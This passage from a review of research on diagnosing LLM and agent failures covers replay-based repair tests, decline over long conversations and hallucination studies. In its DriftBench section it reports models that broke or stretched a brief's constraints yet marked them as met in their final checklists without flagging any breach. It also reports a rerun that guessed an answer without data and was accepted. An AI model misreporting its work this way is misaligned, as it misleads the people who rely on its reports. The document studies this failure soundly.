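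The diagnosis counts as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as partly supported if the agents make clear progress but fewer than two runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no further progress. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents do not carry out the edit.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
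|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench questions from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Maths problems (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The refuted cases show why diagnoses are worth testing. In one, the browsing agent had already opened a data file about train passengers, but the diagnosis was that it had failed to find the file. Telling the agent to open the file again did not help.

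In one inconclusive case, the diagnosis was that the lead agent had got stuck in planning, and the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page. The browsing agent had no tool for doing that, a problem that even an accurate description of the model's reasoning would not have fixed. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

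DoVer's successes are harder to interpret. An edited instruction can contain useful advice, which might rescue a run even if the original instruction was not the mistake. Some of the agents might also have succeeded on a second try without an edit, and the main results include no unedited runs from the same step for comparison.

### Why a successful rerun may be luck

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the outcome changes by chance. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems and kept 536 failed runs. Three annotators independently assigned each failure to one or more of four categories adapted from MAST, such as violating a constraint or repeating steps without progress. They also chose a primary category and marked the earliest step where someone could act on the problem. A fourth annotator reviewed their work and made the final decision.

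The kappa for the primary category was 0.62, and all three annotators chose the same step in 73.9 percent of the runs. In 113 runs (21 percent), the final categories differed from the pooled set of every category that at least one annotator had assigned. The 21 percent is not an error rate, because the reviewer may have dropped a category that only one annotator had chosen.

Luan and colleagues then reran each failed task three times from the beginning. They used the same model and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. According to an AI judge, only 68 percent of the reruns reproduced the original failure. Rerunning a task without changes rarely led to success, so most of the other reruns must have failed in a different way.

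Replay reduces this variation by keeping the earlier steps fixed. Luan and colleagues' software, SymTrace, records every model reply and tool result. To replay a run, it restarts the system and returns the recorded results up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original. After that, the models and tools run live. Replay reproduced the failure 81 percent of the time. It beat a plain rerun by about 10 percentage points when it could reuse only two or three steps, and by about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. In 71 percent of cases, it could reuse only two or three.

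They also compared ways of repairing the 536 failures, a set they named SymFail:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to the last step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after criticism from another agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after the system reflects on its answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain full rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
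| Replay to a suspicious step, with a repair instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

In the last method, software uses rules and an AI judge to look for symptoms such as an ignored constraint or a repeated action. It then replays the run up to the symptom and adds an instruction suited to it. This method repaired 108 failures in one attempt each, while plain reruns repaired 37 in up to three attempts. Both methods that used feedback on the failed answer did worse than plain reruns.

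A rerun may produce an accepted answer without repairing anything. One task was to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run lacked the necessary weather records, and so did all three full-rerun methods. With feedback, the system replied that it could not determine the rate. The plain rerun relied on general historical patterns and answered 30 percent, which the benchmark accepted as correct.

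Some successes are also due to luck. Luan and colleagues took 54 tasks that had succeeded the first time and reran each one three times. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

The targeted method's lead is too large for extra attempts to explain, but it does not show that the method chose the right steps. The method also supplied an instruction at the chosen step, while replays from random steps included none. Giving similar instructions at random steps would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the step. All runs used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the rates may differ for other models.

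### Replaying the original action as a control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a control that removes much of the luck. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock, and a program checks the final state. A judge reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the run to that step, carries out the replacement and lets the same agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo:

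causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Both sets of runs restart from the same point, so the subtraction removes successes the agent could have achieved without a correction. The software also limits how much advice the judge can give by discarding explanatory text and shortening other text.

Canale and Soulis replayed the 62 failed runs from each agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, without changing that action. On average, only 3.5 percent of the replays succeeded. When they started from random steps instead, again keeping the original action, 27.7 percent succeeded. Because the chance of succeeding by luck depends on where a replay starts, the control has to start at the same step as the replay it is compared with.

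Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 judges. Its replacements led to success in 55.8 percent of the continuations, and its causal repair was 51.3 points. The subtraction removed between 2 and 12 points across the judges, so luck explains only a minority of their successes. None of the differences between judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

One run shows how different repairs can compete. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because its email to the customer was missing something the task required. The 13 judges proposed these changes:

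| Step | Replacement | Judges | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A new email to the customer | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven judges, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The control at step 42 did better than the one at step 43, probably because the agent could still write a new email. Replaying step 43 sends the defective email again. With only five continuations, the smaller differences may be chance, but the replacement refund at step 42 seems to have made the outcome worse.

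A new email at step 43 and an order lookup at step 34 both helped. Similarly, in DoVer, several different edits could each repair the same run. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which gives one answer by convention, but finding a repair at one step does not rule out an earlier repair. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would work, although the problem began at step 5.

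GPT-6 Astra came eighth when Canale and Soulis scored the judges by causal repair, though the small differences make any exact ranking uncertain. It would have come first if they had scored each judge by how often it named the step that the other judges most often chose.

Replay also has to restore the run accurately. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 passed strict checks on the printed output, the database changes and the test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 passed. Most of the original mismatches were harmless differences in the expiry times of login tokens. But in four cases, the database contents differed even though the printed output and test results matched. An agent continuing from there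 could read different data and might succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Another problem is that live websites can respond differently when a run is replayed. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia returned an error where it had responded normally in the original run.

### What a successful repair leaves unexplained

If a new email at step 43 makes the run succeed far more often than the original does, the developer has good evidence that changing this step matters. But the cause is still unknown, as it was for the agent that edited the archive folder. The agent may have forgotten the requirement, misunderstood it or thought it unnecessary. The new email would work in any of these cases, because it replaces the wrong action without changing whatever led the agent to choose it.

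Knowing which repair works can sometimes narrow down the possible causes of a failure. In 17 of the failures Canale and Soulis studied, the agent never opened an attached image that might have contained information it needed. Making it open one was often enough for the run to succeed. In those cases, the agent could apply the rules once it had the information, so an inability to apply them did not cause the failure. The repair does not show whether the agent had overlooked the image or decided that it didn't matter.

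*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that makes the same agent choose its action at a step again, without supplying a correction, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The software's tests used artificial cases with known answers. A large shift would show that the choice at that step affects the outcome, but not why the agent chose badly the first time.

The mistake may have begun before the step that a repair identifies. Raj and colleagues point out that many proprietary models do not reveal their reasoning, so an error could arise in that hidden reasoning and become visible only several steps later. Correcting the visible action could still rescue the run.

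## Decline in long conversations: forgetting, misread intent or something else

Some failures build up over a whole conversation. For example, a user states a requirement early on, and several turns later the final answer doesn't meet it. An annotator reading the transcript will probably label this "abandoned context" or "misread intent". Researchers have tested both explanations, and several others, by changing one part of the conversation and measuring whether performance still declines.

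### The same task over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split the requests in 600 tasks from standard benchmarks into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn until the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

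The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths, with ten runs for each task. Scores averaged 39 percent lower when models received a request in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. As a control, the researchers also put the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1 percent of those for the original request, so splitting it had lost little information and the decline came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

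Most of the decline was in consistency. Laban and Hayashi defined a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. A good and a bad run of the same split task differed by about 50 points on average, so a failed transcript often records a task that the model could have completed on another try. Setting the temperature to zero barely helped. In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained, because one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

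Laban and Hayashi attribute the decline to models guessing the missing details, answering too soon and then relying too heavily on those answers. Their evidence comes from the logs. In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from a single request.

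These are correlations. A model that answers late has more of the request when it first answers, which would raise its score even if early answers did no harm. A better test would be to make the same model wait before answering on the same tasks.

In another of their experiments, the simulated user repeated every piece in one message at the end of the split conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when the bulleted list was the only message. Forgetting an earlier message can't explain the remaining 14-point gap, because the latest message contained the complete request in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have made the answers worse.

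### Misread intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants. Users express themselves in different ways, and a model falls back on what an average user would mean. The argument divides the task in two:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

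The sum is over all the intents the user might have. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. If the first stays the same when the request is split, the decline must come from the second.

The formula assumes that the conversation affects the response only through the inferred intent, so it can't be used to argue against other causes. For example, a model could infer the request correctly and still copy a mistake from its previous answer.

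Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A second model then answers the rewritten request without seeing the conversation. They derived the mediator's rules from a few examples in which a model had failed in conversation but succeeded when given the full request. The table gives average scores on four kinds of task.

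| Model | Whole request at once | Request in pieces | Pieces with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 is the mean of GPT-5.2's four task scores. The paper gives an average of 92.7.)

The gains of 20 to 24 points show that the models could do many of the failed tasks when given a tidy request, but they don't establish that the models had misread the original one, because the mediator changes several things at once. In one example, its learned rules are to collect facts only from the user's messages, ignore the AI's replies, put the facts in a logical order and clarify ambiguous terms. Only the rule about ambiguous terms clearly concerns interpretation.

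Merging the messages may be enough. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four kinds of task with Laban and Hayashi's bulleted list, which involved no interpretation, and this was higher than its score with the mediator. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues reordered the pieces and removed some tasks from the test, but it gives little reason to think that interpretation was the main obstacle.

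Liu and colleagues also argue that users leave out crucial details, so no model could recover the intent from the conversation alone. This is true of the early turns, but by the end of a full conversation the simulated user has supplied them all.

In a test for forgetting, GPT-4o-mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 when it was given a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later. This is some evidence that the model did not simply lack access to the facts. The result isn't evidence for misread intent over interference from earlier answers, because a model that keeps reusing a wrong answer might also gain little from seeing the facts again.

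### The model's own earlier replies

A more selective test is to replace each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder and leave the user's messages unchanged. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with Laban and Hayashi's split maths problems in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the recovered cases, the model had previously invented a detail and kept using it, or had carried over faulty reasoning until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

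This is good evidence that earlier replies cause part of the decline, since nobody clarified the user's request. The recovery was only partial, so those replies are probably not the whole cause.

The model's earlier replies matter less in ordinary conversations, where users change the subject or ask questions that stand alone. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4 percent of the later user messages in their sample needed no earlier context. When they removed all the model's earlier replies from real conversations, an AI judge rated its new answers slightly lower. Some replies are needed, for example when a user complains about a reference that the model supplied. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text.

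Huang and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits that a model carries over from its earlier replies. The judge found it in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. The most common type, with 39 cases, was "intent override", in which the model follows an assumption or task from an earlier reply instead of the user's current instruction.

In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model wrote the t-SNE code but kept a distance setting from the UMAP version, which introduced a bug. The instruction was short and clear, and the model wrote correct code when its previous reply was removed, yet an annotator might label the original failure "misread intent".

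Huang and colleagues tested whether pollution was just an effect of length by taking 96 of the flagged turns and replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found no pollution in any of the new responses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pollution by definition comes from an earlier reply, and the judge could hardly find it once those replies were gone. They also report no reruns with the original replies, which would show how many cases disappear by chance. Checking whether the new responses were correct would have been more informative.

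### Imitation inside an agent

Agents may be especially prone to copying their own earlier output, because they often repeat the same kind of action. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in mazes, online shopping and other simulated environments. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier position in the text when it produces the next word.

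As the conversation grew, a steadily larger share of the model's attention went to its own previous turns and a smaller share went to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The share going to the user's messages stayed about the same. Words in a new reply also drew heavily on words at about the same position in previous replies. The tenth word, for example, drew on words around the tenth position. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia and suggest that the model treats its past replies as examples to imitate.

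A maze experiment supports the behavioural part of this account. The agent always started from the same position with the same task, but was given one of two records of its first four moves. One showed an efficient route, and the other showed it going right, left, right and left. The agent played much worse over the next 60 steps when given the second record.

Keeping only the six most recent rounds did not solve the problem, although the planted moves soon dropped out of the history. The agent had apparently copied the pattern into its newer moves, which then served as further bad examples. After the bad start, it scored 3.1 with this method and 32.8 when the software instead let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to one. The starting position was the same throughout, so the difference came from the contents of the history.

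The evidence about attention is less direct. Wan and colleagues trained models to prefer the actions they would choose with a short history over those they would choose with a long one. In Qwen3-8B, the parallel attention pattern weakened by about 11 percent, and the average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B's average score with the full history fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

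Training may also have changed other things that affect performance. The attention figures are averages over all the heads in the model's final layer, and a high weight on some text does not show how much that text affected the answer. Wan and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. A more direct test would be to suppress the parallel attention during a run, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the agent stops repeating itself.

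### Length itself

Another possibility is that models get worse when the input is longer, whatever it contains. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

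Du and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word when the input was 30,000 tokens long, as many as when it was short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent. Across their experiments, they report falls of 13.9 to 85 percent despite perfect retrieval.

To check whether the essays were distracting the models, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, but performance still fell. They then masked the filler so that two open models, Llama and Mistral, could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97 to 47 percent, which distraction can't explain. The researchers think training leaves models worse at handling some distances between pieces of text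 than others.

The effect varies between models. GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 blank tokens, though it lost 7 points on maths problems. Gemini 2.0 did better on the maths problems with the blanks than without them. Du and colleagues did not test recitation in these commercial models, so the models' losses may include failures to find the facts. All the models are old, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current ones.

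Length is unlikely to explain most of the decline that Laban and Hayashi found. Only one of their six task types involved very long inputs. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the request was split over just two messages. Length is a more plausible cause in agent runs that contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Du and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model recites the relevant facts and then answers from a new, short prompt. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on maths problems from 35.5 to 66.7. The mediator also gives the model a short prompt without the old conversation. Either method could help whether the cause was length, earlier replies or a misread request, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

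### Forgetting: the DriftBench experiment

The ability to recite a requirement is also central to DriftBench, a benchmark designed to measure whether models keep to a research brief (Kruthof, 2026, *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*). Each of its 38 briefs sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints (such as a spending limit) and several banned moves. The model writes a proposal and revises it over six turns as the user asks it to make the idea more novel, strengthen the design or add another component.

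After each of the first five turns, the model is asked to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves in a separate copy of the conversation. Its answer isn't added to the main conversation, so it can't serve as a reminder. Restatements after the fifth turn were 97.3 percent accurate on average.

Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model's restatement was at least 80 percent accurate but its final proposal scored below 4 on a 0-to-4 scale for keeping the constraints. Each of the seven models had about 76 runs under pressure. Two AI judges scored the same proposals.

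| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rates differ so much between judges partly because a proposal falls below the threshold of 4 if it stretches even one constraint. Opus gave 91.1 percent of the counted runs exactly 3, which means they stretched a constraint but did not clearly violate one. But when Kruthof used a more sceptical prompt, the judge assigned scores below 3 to 87 percent of the counted runs it checked. The severity ratings therefore depend heavily on the judge.

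The effect of pressure is more certain. Both judges' adherence scores were about a third of a point lower for the pressured conversation than for a single request. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from which condition, found an outright violation in 7.7 percent of the single-request proposals they checked and 36.6 percent of the pressured ones. The number of turns does not explain this, because models kept to the constraints better in equally long conversations where the user wrote "Continue." instead of asking for improvements.

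However, not every breach comes from pressure. Flash-Lite's first proposals, written before the user had asked for any changes, fell short in 42.1 percent of runs. The figure rose to 78.9 percent after one request for changes and to 86.8 percent by the fifth turn.

Kruthof concludes that forgetting does not explain the breaches. The restatements do show that the software had not cut the brief from the input and that the model could find it when asked. But the model could copy the brief from the conversation, so the restatements don't test memory, as Kruthof acknowledges. They also don't show that the model was using the constraints while it wrote the proposal, since a model might look up the constraints to restate them and neglect them when writing.

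Another version helps test this by having the model review the brief after the second and fourth turns. If the model had merely overlooked the constraints, these reviews should have prevented many of the breaches, just as restating the rule should help if the agent that edited the archive folder had missed it. Qwen's breach rate fell from 55.4 to 36.0 percent, but Llama's hardly changed, from 93.4 to 92.1 percent, and the rates of the two Gemini models hardly changed either. Overlooked constraints may therefore explain some of Qwen's breaches but few of Llama's, unless the reviews came too early to affect the final proposal.

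The models rarely reported their breaches. The instructions required a final checklist of constraints, and in five commercial models the structured judge found 282 cases of a stretched or broken constraint. The models included the constraint in the checklist in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a breach.

Conflict between instructions is another possible cause. A user who asks for an extra component may push the proposal over its budget, and the model may prioritize the newer request. Kruthof thinks that deference to the latest message can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under identical prompts. But some models may simply defer more than others. It would be useful to compare requests that conflict with the brief with equally demanding ones that do not.

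### Five "forgetting mechanisms"

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) uses "forgetting" for failures within a single message. Mittal combined a formatting instruction, such as avoiding commas, with an extra task, such as a maths problem. Adding the task lowered compliance in all three models she tested. For example, o4-mini followed the formatting instruction 86.1 percent of the time with no extra task and 66.7 percent of the time with five maths problems.

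Mittal read 187 responses in which the model had done the extra task correctly but broken a formatting instruction that it followed without the task. She sorted them into five "forgetting mechanisms":

| Category | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | 55 | The model followed the instruction in the first task but dropped it in the second |
| Structural abandon | 51 | It changed the required format for the second task |
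| Terminal omission | 44 | It wrote the required ending, then continued |
| Spatial compartmentalisation | 19 | It applied an instruction for the whole response to one part |
| Content or length | 18 | It left out required elements or missed the required length |

These are useful descriptions of where the format broke down, but they do not identify mechanisms in the model. In one "terminal omission", the user asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. It may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have applied it only to the song, which is a reasonable reading. Other examples are harder to excuse. One model was told to avoid commas in its whole response. It avoided them when rewriting a sentence but not in the arithmetic that followed.

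When Mittal put the instruction under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end, compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent. The new prompt also removed the original writing task and often stated that the instruction applied to the entire response. The improvement could come from the reminder, the removal of the writing task or the clearer scope, so it doesn't establish that forgetting caused the earlier failures.

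Mittal hypothesizes that the extra task crowds the instruction out of the model's internal representations, but she did not examine activations. The instruction stayed in the model's input throughout, so "forgetting" can only mean that the instruction stopped affecting the output.

### What "abandoned context" can mean

"Abandoned context" is often an accurate description, since the final answer does not reflect something the user said earlier. But these experiments provide little evidence that the model forgot it. The models could usually reproduce the earlier text, and GPT-4o still did worse when the complete request was in the latest message. "Context Miss" is defined as overlooking relevant information, which is only one of several possible causes.

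Changing the prompt can separate most of these causes, which puts them at the first of the three grades of underdetermination. Suppose a research brief limits spending to $50,000, and after six turns the model proposes a $70,000 project. A developer could run the following checks.

| Check | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log of the model's input | The limit is missing | The software cut it off |
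| Repeat the limit in the latest message | The new proposal stays within it | The model overlooked the limit, or gave later requests priority over it |
| Replace the model's earlier proposals with unrelated text of equal length | The new proposal stays within the limit | The model was carrying over earlier plans |
| Remove the unrelated text as well | Only now does the proposal stay within the limit | The length of the input was causing the problem |
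| Replace "add another component" with a request that costs nothing | The new proposal stays within the limit | The requests were in conflict |

More than one check may succeed, because the causes can combine. For example, the model may exceed the limit in an early proposal when asked for more components, then carry the excess into every later version. As with replays, each check needs several runs with the change and several without it.

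## False answers: missing knowledge or knowledge not used

Models can also fail to use facts they learned in training. Suppose a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model without web access names a band other than Oasis, the correct answer. An annotator would probably label this "hallucination", the usual term for a fluent but false statement. The label is accurate, but it covers at least two causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

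The right fix depends on whether the model has the fact. A model that lacks it needs a search tool or should decline to answer. If the model has it, a different prompt or more reasoning may be enough.

### Deciding whether a model knows a fact

Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's parameters as they would in a database, so they usually test for knowledge by asking the same question several times. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times, once taking the most probable wording of the answer and five times generating the answer with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were, and they excluded questions with one to five correct answers.

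They then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 4 to 24 percent of them incorrectly. The error rate was highest when the prompt began with false answers to other questions, but errors also occurred when the prompt only asked for factual and precise answers. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

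Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts and at most 3.2 percent of those on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between missing and unused knowledge. However, some difference was likely because known facts were defined as those the model had just answered correctly six times, and it will probably do so again after almost any change to the prompt.

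Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the errors by their pattern across those answers. A single transcript can't show whether a wrong answer is a rare slip on a question the model usually gets right, the same mistake it makes most of the time, or one of more than ten different guesses.

They also trained a linear probe on the activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and used it to choose among the 30 answers. For some kinds of error, the probe's choices raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, even though the model did not tend to give the correct answer. The activations apparently contained information about correctness that had little effect on which answer the model gave most often.

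Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a test that also works on commercial models whose activations are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined two properties:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two completion tasks

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

The model attempts each q eight times, and g(q) is the share of its gradable answers that are correct. The completion tasks show the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The four questions omit this context, and two of them reverse the fact. For example, one asks where Oasis first played, and its reverse asks who first played at the Boardwalk.

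GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts encoded but not directly known. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success and as unknown after one failure. But in multiple-choice tests, the models recognised the answers to reverse questions as well as those to direct ones, which is hard to explain if the facts were missing.

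Reasoning can also add errors. On a test of short factual questions, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that 41.4 percent of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions might cause both false facts in the reasoning and false answers, so the paper also compared different attempts at the same question. It concluded that false facts in the reasoning make false answers more likely.

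A hint that gives away very little can also test for unused knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The hint itself contains information. A model told that a president's name starts with "Eisen" could complete the name without having linked that president to the question. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave the same probability. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, even when those tokens were not among their top choices. This suggests that some of the corrected errors were failures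 of recall, but a correction alone does not show that the model knew the fact.

### Asking for the facts separately

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail on a question even when they can supply each fact it depends on. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. For instance, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names. The researchers also asked it, in separate prompts, about the deciding fact for each scientist.

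| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Errors with both facts answered correctly | Errors with both facts answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 60.66% | 1.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 36.26% | 4.95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 55.10% | 1.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 45.31% | 5.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 78.08% | 0.00% |
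| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 80.43% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 57.56% | 3.49% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 53.00% | 2.67% |

(The last two columns are shares of the wrong choices. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.)

Complete ignorance accounts for at most 5.5 percent of the errors in any setting. Partial ignorance could account for many more, because getting one fact wrong could be enough to cause the wrong choice. Of the 699 errors that Claude made with low thinking, it had got both facts right in 424, only one right in 266, and neither right in 9.

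The 424 errors are better evidence of unused knowledge. When Claude got both facts right when asked about them separately, it still chose the wrong scientist 19 percent of the time with low thinking, but only 2.6 percent with high thinking. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, but guessing can't easily explain why more thinking removed most of these errors.

Hu and colleagues also put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, which cut Claude's errors with low thinking from 699 to 5. This shows that the model could compare two profiles, but not whether it had lacked the facts or failed to use them, because the profiles would help in either case.

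It is less clear why the models failed to use the facts. Hu and colleagues propose that an association common in the training data can outweigh the deciding fact. They tested one simple version, that models prefer the more famous name, and found the opposite. With low thinking, Claude was wrong on 17.4 percent of questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and on 34.2 percent of the others. They now suspect that the errors come from associations between a scientist and a particular award, employer or field. They could not measure how common these associations were in the training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

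Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the proposed cause more directly in a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They continued training three open models on invented people and varied how often one fact about a person appeared. The more often the fact appeared, the more it later biased the models' answers towards that person. Frequency can therefore cause this kind of error, but the experiment does not show that it caused any particular error.

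They also neutralised single keywords in the scientist questions, such as the name of an award. This could change the model's preference sharply, but the average effect was about as large for correct answers (0.500 on their scale) as for wrong ones (0.453), so strong dependence on one word is not in itself a sign of error. The model's response after the change is more informative. Removing a misleading keyword often lets the model recover the right answer, whereas removing a helpful one usually leaves it uncertain.

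Tong and colleagues then sorted errors on several datasets into four groups, using repeated answers and a separate test of what the model could do:

| Cause assigned | Scientist questions | Scientist questions with known facts | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Questions about a passage (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge: the model holds a false belief | 5.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
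| Knowledge deficit: it has no settled answer | 43.0% | 14.6% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Context distraction: the wording favours a wrong answer | 34.7% | 57.0% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference: the answer changes between attempts | 15.3% | 26.1% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

(The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent.)

On these figures, "hallucination" most often means false or missing knowledge in trivia, and distraction in questions about a passage. But the assignment rules differ between datasets, and Tong and colleagues warn that their categories don't identify a unique mechanism. For example, the second column includes only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts, according to a separate test. Yet 14.6 percent of the errors in that column are attributed to a lack of knowledge, so two reasonable tests of knowledge disagreed about those cases.

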